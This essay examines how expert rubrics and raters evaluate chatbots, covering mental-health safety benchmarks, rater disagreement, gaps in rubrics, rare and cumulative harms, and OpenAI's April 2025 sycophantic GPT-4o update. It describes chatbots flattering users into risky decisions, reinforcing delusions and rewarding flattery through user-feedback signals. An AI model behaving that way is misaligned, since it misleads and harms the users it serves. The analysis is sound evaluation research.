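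*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* describes the later validation, in which six clinicians rated 90 new conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. Alpha was 0.77, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.82. Three clinicians rating five aspects of 90 conversations produce 1,350 pairs of ratings. According to the paper's counts, 229 of those pairs (17%) differed, compared with 57% in the first trial.

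Several things had changed. The developers had revised the rubric and replaced broad judgements with a form of 30 specific items. The answers determined the rating for each aspect. The clinicians had trained and practised together, and after every 30 conversations the researchers calculated their agreement and gave them general feedback. The conversations, chatbots and group of clinicians were also different, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from training and how much from the new form.

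Part of the improvement may also come from the clinicians' shared employer. All six worked for Spring Health, as did the paper's authors, and the paper acknowledges that a shared culture and shared procedures for managing risk could have raised agreement. Clinicians from six different hospitals might have agreed less after the same training.

On the specific form, the most common disagreement, at 27.5% of the total, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. A single serious failing puts the whole aspect in the worst category, so two clinicians who disagree only about whether the chatbot gave a valid crisis line can give it opposite ratings. Such a dispute is at least easy to trace and settle, because the form records which item caused it.

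VERA-MH's LLM judge improved over the same period. The first version rated the chatbot's behaviour as best practice 88% of the time, compared with 46% for the clinicians, and never rated it "actively damaging", which the clinicians did 7% of the time. In the validation, GPT-4o used the same form as the clinicians and reached an alpha of 0.81 with their majority verdict. Three other models reached between 0.77 and 0.82. Even so, the four judges missed between 15% and 23% of the cases that the clinicians' consensus rated as having a high potential for harm. GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians most about conversations in which it was also the chatbot (0.92) and least about those with Gemini 3 (0.71). This may not be favouritism, since the clinicians also agreed with one another most about GPT-4o.

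Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) found lower agreement in *SAFE-Teen*, although clinicians had worked just as hard on its rubric. *SAFE-Teen* tests how chatbots respond to teenagers, using 22 criteria that the team refined over 11 rounds of review and practice scoring. Ten clinicians then rated 30 simulated conversations in two calibration rounds, with three clinicians per conversation, and their alpha was 0.55. The team updated the rubric after these rounds, so agreement on the final version could be higher.

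Most of the disagreement was about whether a criterion applied to the conversation, which each clinician had to decide first. If a teenager says they "can't do this anymore", one clinician may apply the criterion for indirect suicide risk, while another hears a complaint about homework. Mock and colleagues also give a real example of how a high percentage can mislead. Their chosen LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, matched the clinicians' majority on 91% of conversation-criterion pairs, but alpha was only 0.63, because in most pairs the criterion didn't apply and that was easy to tell.

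More specific criteria seem to help raters agree, even without much training. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google system that holds medical consultations by video. Resident physicians played the patients and rated each consultation immediately afterwards. They used one rubric with general questions for every consultation and another with criteria written for the particular case, such as asking a patient with back pain about fever. In ten of the cases, two residents played the same patient, so the researchers could test whether both ranked the Google system, an OpenAI system and the human doctors in the same order.

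Kendall's tau-b is 1 when two rankings match, near 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. It ranged from 0.545 to 0.915 for the case-specific criteria and from −0.063 to 0.862 for the general questions.

| General question | Tau-b |
|---|---|
| Did the doctor ask about family history? | 0.862 |
| Did the doctor ask about past medical history? | 0.728 |
| How empathic was the doctor? | 0.438 |
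| Did the doctor explain clearly? | 0.144 |
| Did the doctor notice and address the patient's concerns? | −0.063 |

Among the general questions, raters agree most on those about things they can observe, such as whether the doctor asked about the patient's family. Agreement may therefore depend more on whether a criterion describes something the rater can see or hear than on whether it is specific to one case.

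The comparison has other weaknesses. Each case-specific score sums several items, so random errors partly cancel, while each general score is a single rating. The two residents also held separate consultations, so their ratings may differ because a system really was clearer in one than in the other. They knew when they were talking to a human doctor, so a shared belief that doctors are better could have made their rankings match. Shah and colleagues cite older research on medical students' examinations in which general rubrics performed better than case-specific ones, though they doubt that this applies to AI systems.

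Finch and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared rating methods using online annotators instead of experts. Annotators generally agreed better when they marked whether a chatbot's reply showed a listed behaviour, such as contradicting itself, than when they scored qualities such as consistency from 1 to 5. To score consistency, an annotator has to notice a contradiction and then decide how much it matters, while labelling the contradiction only requires noticing it.

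### Why the studies diverge

These results look contradictory, but the studies put different questions to different people.

| Study | Experts | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Three psychiatrists with different approaches | Eight broad qualities of a single reply | ICC 0.27 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | 186 physicians | Whether a reply meets a stated criterion | 77.5% of cases unanimous |
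| Belli and colleagues | 15 clinicians with limited training | Five aspects of a conversation | 43% of pairs match |
| *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* | Six trained clinicians from one company | Five aspects, through 30 specific items | 83% of pairs match, alpha 0.77 |
| Mock and colleagues | Ten clinicians, during calibration | 22 criteria, including whether each applies | Alpha 0.55 |

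Broad questions leave room for raters to apply their own standards. Expert A and Expert C each used their own rule to answer "How good are the boundaries?", and their average scores on that question differed by 1.69 points. HealthBench's physicians had less room because the criterion specified what to look for, which is probably one reason their general severity mattered so little.

Agreement also depends on which raters the researchers choose. Jafari and colleagues chose psychiatrists who differed from one another because they were looking for disagreement. The clinicians in the VERA-MH validation shared an employer, which suited researchers who wanted a consistent standard for checking an LLM judge. We therefore can't infer from either study's agreement figure how far three randomly chosen clinicians would agree.

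The material being rated also affects the agreement statistics. In the VERA-MH validation, the ratings were spread fairly evenly: 31% were best practice, 34% suboptimal, 24% potentially harmful and the rest not relevant. The psychiatrists' average scores, by contrast, all lay between 3.6 and 4.2, which suggests that many of the replies were of similar quality. As in the pharmacist's case, similar replies lower the ICC even if the raters are careful. The small spread can't explain the gap of 1.69 points, though, because that gap is in the scores themselves.

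Finally, the psychiatrists read isolated replies, while the clinicians in the VERA-MH validation read conversations of up to 20 turns. Raters learn more about the user from a longer conversation, which the HealthBench results suggest should reduce disagreement. But they also have more to disagree about, which may be why the clinicians in VERA-MH's practice sessions were less consistent when rating chatbots that wrote long replies covering many points.

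### What averaging does

Whether it is sensible to combine raters' scores into an average or a majority verdict depends on why the raters disagree.

If every reply has a right score and each rater misses it by a random amount, averaging works well. Averaging three raters' scores cuts the variance of the error to a third, which is why the psychiatrists' overall ICC rises from 0.269 for one rater to 0.525 for the average of three. By the same calculation, a team would need 11 psychiatrists to reach 0.80 overall and 42 to reach 0.80 for boundaries. On this view, disagreement is mainly a problem of cost, and training raters is a cheaper way to reduce it than adding more.

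If raters hold different standards, averaging their scores produces a number that none of them thinks is right. When Expert A gives a reply a 4 for boundaries and Expert C gives it a 2, the average is 3, which doesn't help the developer decide whether the chatbot should remind users that it is an AI. Adding raters doesn't solve this. If 60% of psychiatrists would give the reply a 4 and 40% would give it a 2, the average will approach 3.2 as the panel grows, which only measures how common each standard is among the people the team hired. Jafari and colleagues therefore call averaging a policy choice that teams make without noticing.

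A majority verdict hides disagreement among experts. In the VERA-MH validation, about a quarter of the verdicts used to assess the LLM judge were two-to-one splits. The majority corrected the dissenting clinician if they had made a mistake, but if they were applying a legitimate, stricter standard, an LLM judge that agreed with them counted as wrong.

Jafari and colleagues propose that experts state their approach before they start, and that teams keep the scores separate, labelled by approach. A crisis line could then give more weight to scores from psychiatrists whose approach suits callers in immediate danger. The researchers admit that this doesn't work for a general-purpose chatbot, where no one can tell in advance whether the next user is in crisis or only curious. They also suggest sending the replies on which experts disagree for closer human review. A team can do this with replies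 that several experts have already scored, but for new replies it would have to predict the disagreement, which Borgohain and Mariathas could barely do.

Keeping the scores separate also has drawbacks. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot eventually needs a single answer, and not every odd score reflects a professional philosophy. In VERA-MH's first trial, many of the disputes probably came from limited training and an unclear rubric, as Belli and colleagues thought. A different group of clinicians took part in the validation, with more training and a more specific form, and they disagreed far less. However, Jafari and colleagues argue that long calibration can push raters into conformity, so that their scores reflect the group rather than their own judgement. The VERA-MH results can't rule this out, because raters who have all learned one member's opinion will agree just as well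 as raters who have learned to read the rubric.

Having the same experts score the same replies twice would separate pattern noise from occasion noise and help to separate the two explanations. If Expert C gave a 2 for boundaries both times, the score would reflect a standard. If the score changed to a 4, much of the disagreement between experts would be the kind that also occurs within one expert. None of these studies had its experts score the same replies twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice and confirmed their own earlier diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, only 53% of the time. If physicians who rate chatbots are nearly as inconsistent, much of their disagreement with each other comes from that inconsistency.

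I think each explanation is right about some disputes, and that teams can often separate the two kinds by rewriting the criterion. "Sets appropriate boundaries" covers both what a reply contains and what it must contain. Experts A and C would almost certainly agree on whether a reply tells the user that it comes from an AI, and on whether it recommends professional help. They disagree about whether the AI reminder is compulsory. If two yes-or-no criteria replaced the five-point scale, the raters would only have to report what the reply contains, and averaging their verdicts would do no harm. The evaluation architect would then have to decide how many points the reminder is worth, and could publish that decision so that Expert C can object to it.

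## Why a rubric written in advance leaves things out

Splitting a vague criterion into narrow yes-or-no items helps experts agree, but only about the behaviour those items describe. If a chatbot does harm in a way that no criterion mentions, the harm doesn't lower its score, however many experts read the conversation.

### Full marks for bad advice

Suppose a 57-year-old office manager tells two chatbots that she wants to cash in her whole pension and open a café. She has never worked in one, and her sister has urged her to wait. Financial advisers wrote the following rubric before the test.

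| Criterion | Points | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that tax is due on the withdrawal | +6 | yes | yes |
| Says that she can't reverse the withdrawal | +6 | yes | yes |
| Suggests speaking to a qualified adviser | +5 | yes | yes |
| Explains how to request the money | +3 | yes | no |
| Recommends a particular investment product | −8 | no | no |

Chatbot A covers every point correctly. It also calls her plan visionary, tells her that great founders ignore cautious relatives, and encourages her to resign this week. Chatbot B leaves out the paperwork, but asks how long the café could run at a loss and suggests working in one for a month first. A scores 20 out of 20 and B scores 17. Even if all the advisers preferred B's reply, they would have to rank A's higher under the rubric.

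In the HealthBench formula, flattery is in effect a criterion with a weight of zero. Let $z_u$ be 1 if the reply flatters the user into a bad decision and 0 if it doesn't:

$$s = \frac{\sum_j z_j w_j + 0 \cdot z_u}{\sum_j \max(0, w_j) + 0}$$

The score is the same for either value of $z_u$ because $z_u$ is multiplied by zero. More raters would make the verdicts on the listed criteria more accurate, but they would not change that zero weight.

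Flattery can still lower a score indirectly. A rater who dislikes a flattering reply may mark it down on another criterion, which is easier on a five-point scale for helpfulness than on a yes-or-no item about tax. Chatbots that flatter people may also tend to leave out warnings, and the listed criteria would then lower the scores of some of these chatbots. Neither effect is dependable, because the first requires raters to ignore their instructions and a developer could remove the second by training the chatbot to include the warnings without reducing its flattery.

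### An older argument about essays

University teachers have the same difficulty with essays. *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) compares two ways of marking. In analytic grading, the teacher judges the work on each preset criterion and combines the results, usually with a formula. In holistic grading, the teacher first judges the work as a whole and then gives reasons for the judgment. According to Sadler, experienced markers often notice that the two methods give different results. For example, they may consider an essay brilliant even though it isn't outstanding on every criterion, or mediocre even though it does well on all of them.

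Sometimes a marker can name an important quality that the list of criteria omits. Sadler calls this an "emergent" criterion. The marker can't openly use it, because giving students a fixed list amounts to a promise that nothing else will count. Some markers therefore adjust the scores on the listed criteria until the total matches the grade they think is right. Teams that evaluate chatbots also have a reason to keep their criteria fixed. If a team adds flattery to its rubric in June, it can't compare June's scores with March's unless it rescores the March conversations.

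Sadler treats any list of criteria as a sample from a larger pool. Published rubrics for essays commonly contain 6 to 12 criteria, while one collection compiled from such lists had more than 50 and was still incomplete. Chatbot rubrics are often about as short, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation in HealthBench. Rubric writers usually choose the criteria they consider most important, so the problem is smaller than these counts suggest. But they may still leave out a criterion that rarely matters and is decisive in a particular conversation.

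He also proposes a two-part test of whether a list covers enough. Nobody should be able to find or invent an outstanding work that fails to excel on all the criteria, or a work that is strong on all the criteria but not good. The pension rubric fails the second part because of Chatbot A's reply. One such example proves that a rubric is incomplete, but failing to think of one proves little, since the people looking may share the blind spots of the people who wrote the rubric.

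The evidence for how often this happens is weak, since Sadler discussed these problems with academics but gives no figures for their frequency. He also assumes that each work has a "true" grade, though he acknowledges that it is unclear what that would be. This matters for chatbots because the three psychiatrists whom Jafari and colleagues interviewed each had a different overall idea of a good reply. Even without a true grade, a list is incomplete if it omits a fault that the experts would agree is serious once someone had pointed it out.

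Sadler excludes tasks whose criteria cover everything that "quality" means, such as some technical problems where a solution only has to be correct, efficient and robust. Unlike giving advice, reserving a table comes close to being such a task, because the chatbot mainly has to get the date, time and number of guests right.

### How criteria change during grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports that software developers revised their criteria as they graded, which it calls criteria drift. This happened in tests of EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks for a language model's output. GPT-4 suggests yes-or-no criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several possible checks for each criterion, some as code and some as instructions to an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks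 sample outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the check for each criterion that best matches those marks.

Nine people who had built products with language models tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. GPT-3.5 Turbo had produced 100 outputs for the standard task, which was to pick out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and describe each in a sentence. Two participants chose to grade some outputs before seeing any criteria, and the other seven started with criteria, mostly ones GPT-4 had suggested.

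Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them had required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most were. Another participant noticed that some outputs contained the hashtag "#Nike" while others contained "Nike", and began to wonder whether a name taken from a hashtag was acceptable at all, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

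One participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks. Doing this would improve the participant's measured reliability but make the marks a worse record of what the participant now believed.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully determine their criteria before judging outputs. They also doubt that participants would have reached final criteria with more time, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and a new model or changed instructions would produce different outputs. They compare this to a court, where new cases keep coming and standards are never fully settled.

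The experiment shows that several people failed to settle their criteria in 40 minutes, not that doing so is impossible. The participants had answered a Twitter post for people interested in "who validates the validators", so they may have been unusually willing to question an evaluation. None of them rated a dialogue, and picking names out of tweets requires no professional knowledge. Most also started from a list of criteria that GPT-4 had written in moments. A panel of clinicians that spends months on its criteria should have fewer surprises, although the *SAFE-Teen* team still needed 11 rounds of review and practice scoring.

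Nobody can be sure that a rubric is complete before seeing what a system does, because the system may do something that nobody has imagined. Sadler's pool of unused criteria supports this, as does Shankar and colleagues' observation that teachers revise their rubrics as they mark more assignments and find common errors.

### Learning from the outputs or overfitting to them

People who change their criteria after reading outputs may have learned what matters, or the outputs may have swayed them. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) raise this question in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, after a study with people closer to the experts who rate chatbots. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used a dietitian or tutor. For each of three requests to a chatbot, such as one for dietary advice about Crohn's disease, participants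 spent about ten minutes writing criteria for a good answer, then about 15 minutes reading three models' answers and revising or adding criteria. Five language models went through the same two stages.

The dietitians wrote about different subjects in the two stages. These are the average numbers of criteria they created on some of them:

| Subject | Before reading answers | After reading answers |
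|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is understandable | 0 | 4.2 |
| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 |
| Safety of the diet | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Follow-up questions to the user | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Personalisation | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The second column counts only new and revised criteria, so a lower number doesn't mean the dietitians dropped their earlier ones. The first row shows that before reading any answers, none of them had written a criterion about whether a patient could understand the advice, even though this is a familiar concern for dietitians. A rubric fixed at that point would have given it no weight.

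Some of the additions were corrections. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after reading an answer that recommended them. In other additions, the dietitians seem to have copied whatever the answers happened to contain. After reading an answer that opened by calling a cereal a poor choice, one dietitian added that an answer should settle this "right away". Another asked for a bulleted list of foods beneath the recommendations.

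Szymanski and colleagues compare the copying to overfitting, in which a statistical model fits its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. A criterion that requires bullet points would penalise a chatbot that gave equally good advice in a paragraph. The loosened rule about proper nouns in the EvalGen study may be a similar case. The participants may have realised that their rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to what GPT-3.5 Turbo could manage.

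A team could check for overfitting by applying the new criteria to answers from other chatbots and asking different experts whether the answers that meet them are better. Neither study did this. Szymanski and colleagues also asked participants to revise or add criteria, so some additions were to be expected, and they had no comparison group that spent the extra 15 minutes thinking without answers to read. Their study therefore can't show how many of the new criteria came from the answers and how many from a second chance to think.

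If a team has a language model derive its rubric from a chatbot's answers, the rubric might reward the chatbot's mistakes. People added criteria when an answer was wrong or incomplete, while models mostly described what the answer already contained. In one case, a model added a criterion requiring the chatbot to explain the glycaemic index, a measure of how quickly a food raises blood sugar, while a dietitian added one requiring it to avoid the term.

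Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any output, so that professional standards come first, and then review outputs if the budget allows. Shankar and colleagues want people to refine their criteria while they grade outputs. The difference may come partly from the participants, since a dietitian already knows how much fibre a breakfast cereal should contain, but few people have a settled view on hashtags. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) agrees with Shankar and colleagues and criticises several evaluation tools for requiring criteria up front. But it adds that finding criteria in outputs isn't enough for scoring, because the resulting rules must also account for every other input.

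Raters' standards can change between two rounds of rating even if the rubric stays the same. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes a way to correct for this in ratings of research ideas. The same people rated ideas in two waves, with some ideas serving as controls. The researchers subtracted each person's change on the control ideas from their later ratings of the AI system's ideas.

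Suppose a rater's average for the control ideas falls from 3.4 to 3.0, while their average for the system's ideas rises from 3.5 to 3.6. The rater has become 0.4 points stricter, so the system's corrected second average is 4.0, an improvement of 0.5 rather than 0.1. The correction works for a general change in strictness. If the rater had instead started to penalise flattery, and the control ideas contained none, the control scores would stay the same and the correction would miss the change.

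### Behaviour that the test never brings out

Even a listed fault can affect a score only if it occurs during the test and somebody notices it. If a fault lowers a conversation's score by *w*, occurs in a share *f* of the test conversations, and raters notice it in a share *d* of those, it lowers the average by

$$\Delta = w \times f \times d$$

Leaving a fault out of the rubric makes *w* zero. The evaluation designer can also accidentally make *f* zero by choosing scenarios in which the fault cannot occur. If every test user asks a factual question about pensions and none proposes a plan, the chatbot has no plan to flatter, so a criterion about flattery would make no difference.

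Many safety tests give such behaviour little chance to appear. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, cite reviews showing that most safety tests evaluate single replies to prompts written by researchers. Tests with human participants or longer conversations often assume that the user is trying to misuse the system. Neither kind of test covers the office manager, who isn't asking an isolated question or trying to do harm.

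Ibrahim and colleagues also object that evaluations tend to assume a "universal" user. They point to studies in which models refused dangerous requests more or less often depending on who the user appeared to be, and gave more toxic responses to African American English than to Standard American English. An evaluation whose test users all write in Standard American English would miss the second problem, even if its rubric included a good criterion for it.

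Simulated users, played by language models, can make longer and more varied tests affordable, but their behaviour limits what a test can reveal. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first gave their simulated users only a persona, a description of the user's situation, feelings and aims. Some became hostile immediately, and others stayed emotionally flat throughout.

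Deng and colleagues then divided each conversation into five equal stages. The simulated user first raises a morally difficult situation, then becomes judgemental, expresses blame or frustration, challenges the chatbot, and finally restates their position wearily. The personas came from 298 existing dialogues on topics ranging from serious crimes to harmless matters. The chatbots generally stayed polite, but they were more likely to fail as the user became more emotional. Some sympathised so much that they stopped setting limits, and others repeated moral advice. A test that ended after the first stage would have missed many of these failures.

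The five stages all lead towards anger and moral detachment, and Deng and colleagues say that they were not trying to reproduce real users in full. The simulation would therefore be unlikely to show how the chatbot responds to a user who grows steadily more cheerful and attached to it.

Scenarios also lose value once developers train on them. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, warn that a model trained on a fixed set of prompts can overfit to those prompts. A high score then shows that the model handles them well, but is weaker evidence of how it would treat other users.

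### How often a test misses a rare behaviour

A harmful behaviour may be too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size. If it occurs in a proportion *p* of conversations, the chance that one conversation doesn't contain it is 1 − *p*. For *n* independent conversations, the chance that none contains it is

$$P(\text{none}) = (1-p)^n$$

If the behaviour occurs once in 10,000 conversations and the team tests 500, this is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 95%. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the team must bring $(1-p)^n$ down to 0.05:

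$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If *p* is 1 in 10,000, that means about 30,000 conversations. The same formula gives the highest rate reasonably compatible with a test in which the behaviour never appeared.

| Conversations tested | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 behaviour | Highest rate compatible with seeing none (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 130, QUEST's minimum for clinical decision support | 98.7% | 1 in 44 |
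| 500 | 95.1% | 1 in 167 |
| 5,000, as in HealthBench | 60.7% | 1 in 1,670 |
| 30,000 | 5.0% | 1 in 10,000 |

A chatbot that holds a million conversations a day would show this behaviour about 100 times a day. One clinician would need 10,000 hours to read 30,000 test conversations at 20 minutes each, which would cost $1 million at $100 an hour. If the clinician recognised the behaviour only half the time, the team would need about 60,000 conversations.

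The calculation also assumes that the conversations resemble real use and aren't repeated runs of a few scenarios. If none of the scenarios can trigger the behaviour, *p* is zero in the test and running more conversations won't reveal it.

Targeted scenarios can reveal a rare behaviour in far fewer conversations, but a team will write them only if it already suspects the behaviour. Suppose a chatbot flatters users into bad decisions once in 10,000 ordinary conversations, but once in 50 when a user describes a risky plan and asks for encouragement. About 150 conversations of the second kind would give a 95% chance of seeing the flattery at least once.

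Finding a rare fault also barely changes an average score. If a reply lost 10 of 20 possible points for flattery, its score would fall by 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1. If this happened in 1 of every 10,000 replies, the chatbot's average would fall by only 0.00005, and the published score would look the same.

### Harm that builds up over a conversation

Some harm may come from many replies that would each pass a safety check. Ibrahim and colleagues imagine a student who talks to a chatbot every day for months. Each reply is acceptable, but together they gradually change how the student makes decisions and leave the student emotionally dependent.

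Suppose a user starts out 30% sure that his neighbours are spying on him. The chatbot never says that they are, but each reply is slightly too sympathetic and raises his certainty by 1.5 percentage points. After 40 replies he is 90% sure. Experts who read each reply in isolation could reasonably pass all 40, so the chatbot could get a perfect score whether they rated every reply or only the last. Even if the researchers had thought to measure his certainty, a five-turn test would have shown a rise of only 7.5 points.

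Morrin and colleagues, a group that includes several psychiatrists, argue that much of the risk to mental health arises gradually, as a minority of users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Newer multi-turn tests tend to use five turns, while harmful exchanges often run to hundreds. Five turns are 2.5% of a 200-turn conversation, and even the 20 turns in a K-Bench conversation are only 10%.

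Some evidence suggests that chatbots behave differently as conversations get longer. Morrin and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 200,000 simulated conversations, which found that models performed worse over several turns than in a single turn. They also describe an OpenAI evaluation using conversations of up to 40 turns about suicide and self-harm. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as these conversations grew longer, while the October version was more stable. A short test would probably have made the two versions look more alike.

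These results show that chatbots get worse during long conversations, but not that the conversations harm people. The article by Morrin and colleagues is a viewpoint that relies partly on individual cases. These can't show how common the harm is or whether the chatbot caused it, since people who are becoming unwell may also use chatbots more. Morrin and colleagues call for research that would move the debate "from anecdotes to denominators and effect sizes". Their criticism of short tests holds whatever that research finds, because a five-turn test can't show that a 200-turn conversation is safe.

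They object to scoring replies without regard to their order, but not to looking at each turn. They describe Psychosis-bench, which uses 12-turn scenarios and has an LLM judge record whether the chatbot is challenging, continuing or amplifying a delusion as the conversation develops. A rater can see a drift in that sequence that an average would hide. But someone still has to decide in advance to track delusions.

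Even a complete transcript may not give raters enough information. Morrin and colleagues point out that two people can write similar messages in very different mental states, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who reveal the least. A user may also have stopped sleeping or seeing friends without mentioning it. Similarly, Ibrahim and colleagues argue that an expert can identify manipulative language in a reply, but that finding out whether it changed the user's decision requires measuring what the user did.

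### Adding "overall safety" to the rubric

Adding a broad criterion such as "overall safety" can help a rubric cover faults that nobody foresaw. Suppose the financial advisers add a 5-point criterion, "The reply is safe overall", to the pension rubric. If they decide that Chatbot A's reply fails it and Chatbot B's passes, A scores 20 out of 25 (0.80) and B scores 22 out of 25 (0.88), so the better reply now ranks higher.

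However, the result depends on a single verdict, and advisers may well disagree about it. One may fail A's reply because it pushes the user to resign, while another may pass it because it gave her all the facts and she is an adult. If the second view prevails, A scores 1.00 and B stays at 0.88. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study agreed poorly about likelihood of harm, one of the qualities closest to overall safety. The intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.161, so a team would need to average the ratings of 21 psychiatrists to reach a reliability of 0.80.

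How a team combines its raters' verdicts matters as much as the number of raters. Suppose three advisers judge independently, and each has a 30% chance of objecting to a flattering reply and a 10% chance of objecting to a sound one.

| Rule for marking a reply unsafe | Flattering replies caught | Sound replies wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of three advisers object | 21.6% | 2.8% |
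| At least one adviser objects | 65.7% | 27.1% |

In a test of 500 replies, five of them flattering, marking a reply only when most raters object would catch about one of the five and wrongly mark 14 sound replies. Marking a reply when any rater objects would catch about three but wrongly mark 134. A team that wants to catch problems its rubric didn't anticipate therefore has to accept many false alarms. Requiring a majority makes scores more stable but discards most of the early warnings.

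Sadler also objects to a criterion called "overall assessment", which usually has the same status as the other criteria even though it includes what they already measure. If a reply gives the wrong tax rate, the advisers may take off points for accuracy and again for overall safety, while a reply whose only fault is flattery loses points once.

Raters also can't use the criterion to object to behaviour that never appeared in the test. When they do object, their reasons may be more useful than the mark. Szymanski and colleagues found that participants sometimes left a criterion broad on purpose, to show where people would need to discuss the answer. A developer who sees a "no" for overall safety knows that an adviser disliked something in Chatbot A's reply, but would need a written comment to learn that it was the flattery.

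## Chatbot behaviours discovered after release

An emergent behaviour is one that appears in use and that no evaluation criterion covered. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers felt that something was wrong with a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, but had no criterion for saying why. OpenAI released it anyway and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. The case is unusually well documented, mainly because OpenAI published an account of its mistakes.

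### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an updated model that was sycophantic, meaning it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI shapes a chatbot's manner partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, and OpenAI sets the weight of each. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

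An invented example shows how a new signal can change what a model learns. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the user-feedback signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If user feedback has a weight of *u* and the main signal has the rest, the total rewards are

$$R_{\text{honest}} = 0.8(1-u) + 0.4u \qquad R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.5(1-u) + 0.9u$$

With *u* at 0.2, honesty scores higher than flattery, 0.72 to 0.58. With *u* at 0.5, flattery scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. The two are equal at 0.375, and flattery can overtake honesty without anyone intending it. Similarly, OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

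An ordinary update went through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets for maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed |
| Expert testing | Experienced model designers talked freely to the model | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
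| A/B test | A small number of users tried it, and OpenAI tracked their ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of the formal evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its release process.

OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about the model's tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes a clearer warning. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts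 could be true if the team discussed the problem without recording it as a formal finding. But if the employees are right, the testers had specifically identified sycophancy as the problem.

OpenAI's leaders released the update because they gave the favourable data more weight than the testers' doubts. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By the weekend people were complaining about excessive and inappropriate praise, as Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours.

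The restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had this fault, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version was one of them. OpenAI kept the March version because it was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessor. Public ridicule exposed the extreme version in two days, but the milder one had already been in use for a month.

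### Why the user data was poor reassurance

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, says OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule its testers. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, is more sympathetic. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check, and notes that models often seem odd in ways that are hard to identify. Researchers spend their careers improving measurable scores, so they see delaying a release because of a feeling as risky.

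The testers' unease may well have been weak evidence. Suppose that 1 in 10 updates is seriously sycophantic, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of those and 30% of the others. When they feel uneasy, the chance that the update is sycophantic is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.3} \approx 0.23$$

On these invented figures, a company that withheld every such update would be wrong about three times in four. Withholding them would still make sense if releasing a sycophantic update did more than about 3.4 times as much damage as delaying a sound one.

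A good A/B result should reduce the testers' worry only if sycophantic updates are less likely than sound ones to get one. But people tend to like flattery. If 90% of sycophantic updates and 70% of sound ones did well with users, a good result would raise the chance that an update was sycophantic from 23% to 28%. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up data as part of both training and testing, so any weakness in that signal affected both. The A/B test was still useful for detecting other faults, such as slow or useless answers, but it couldn't settle this disagreement.

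### Unimagined, unmeasured or overruled

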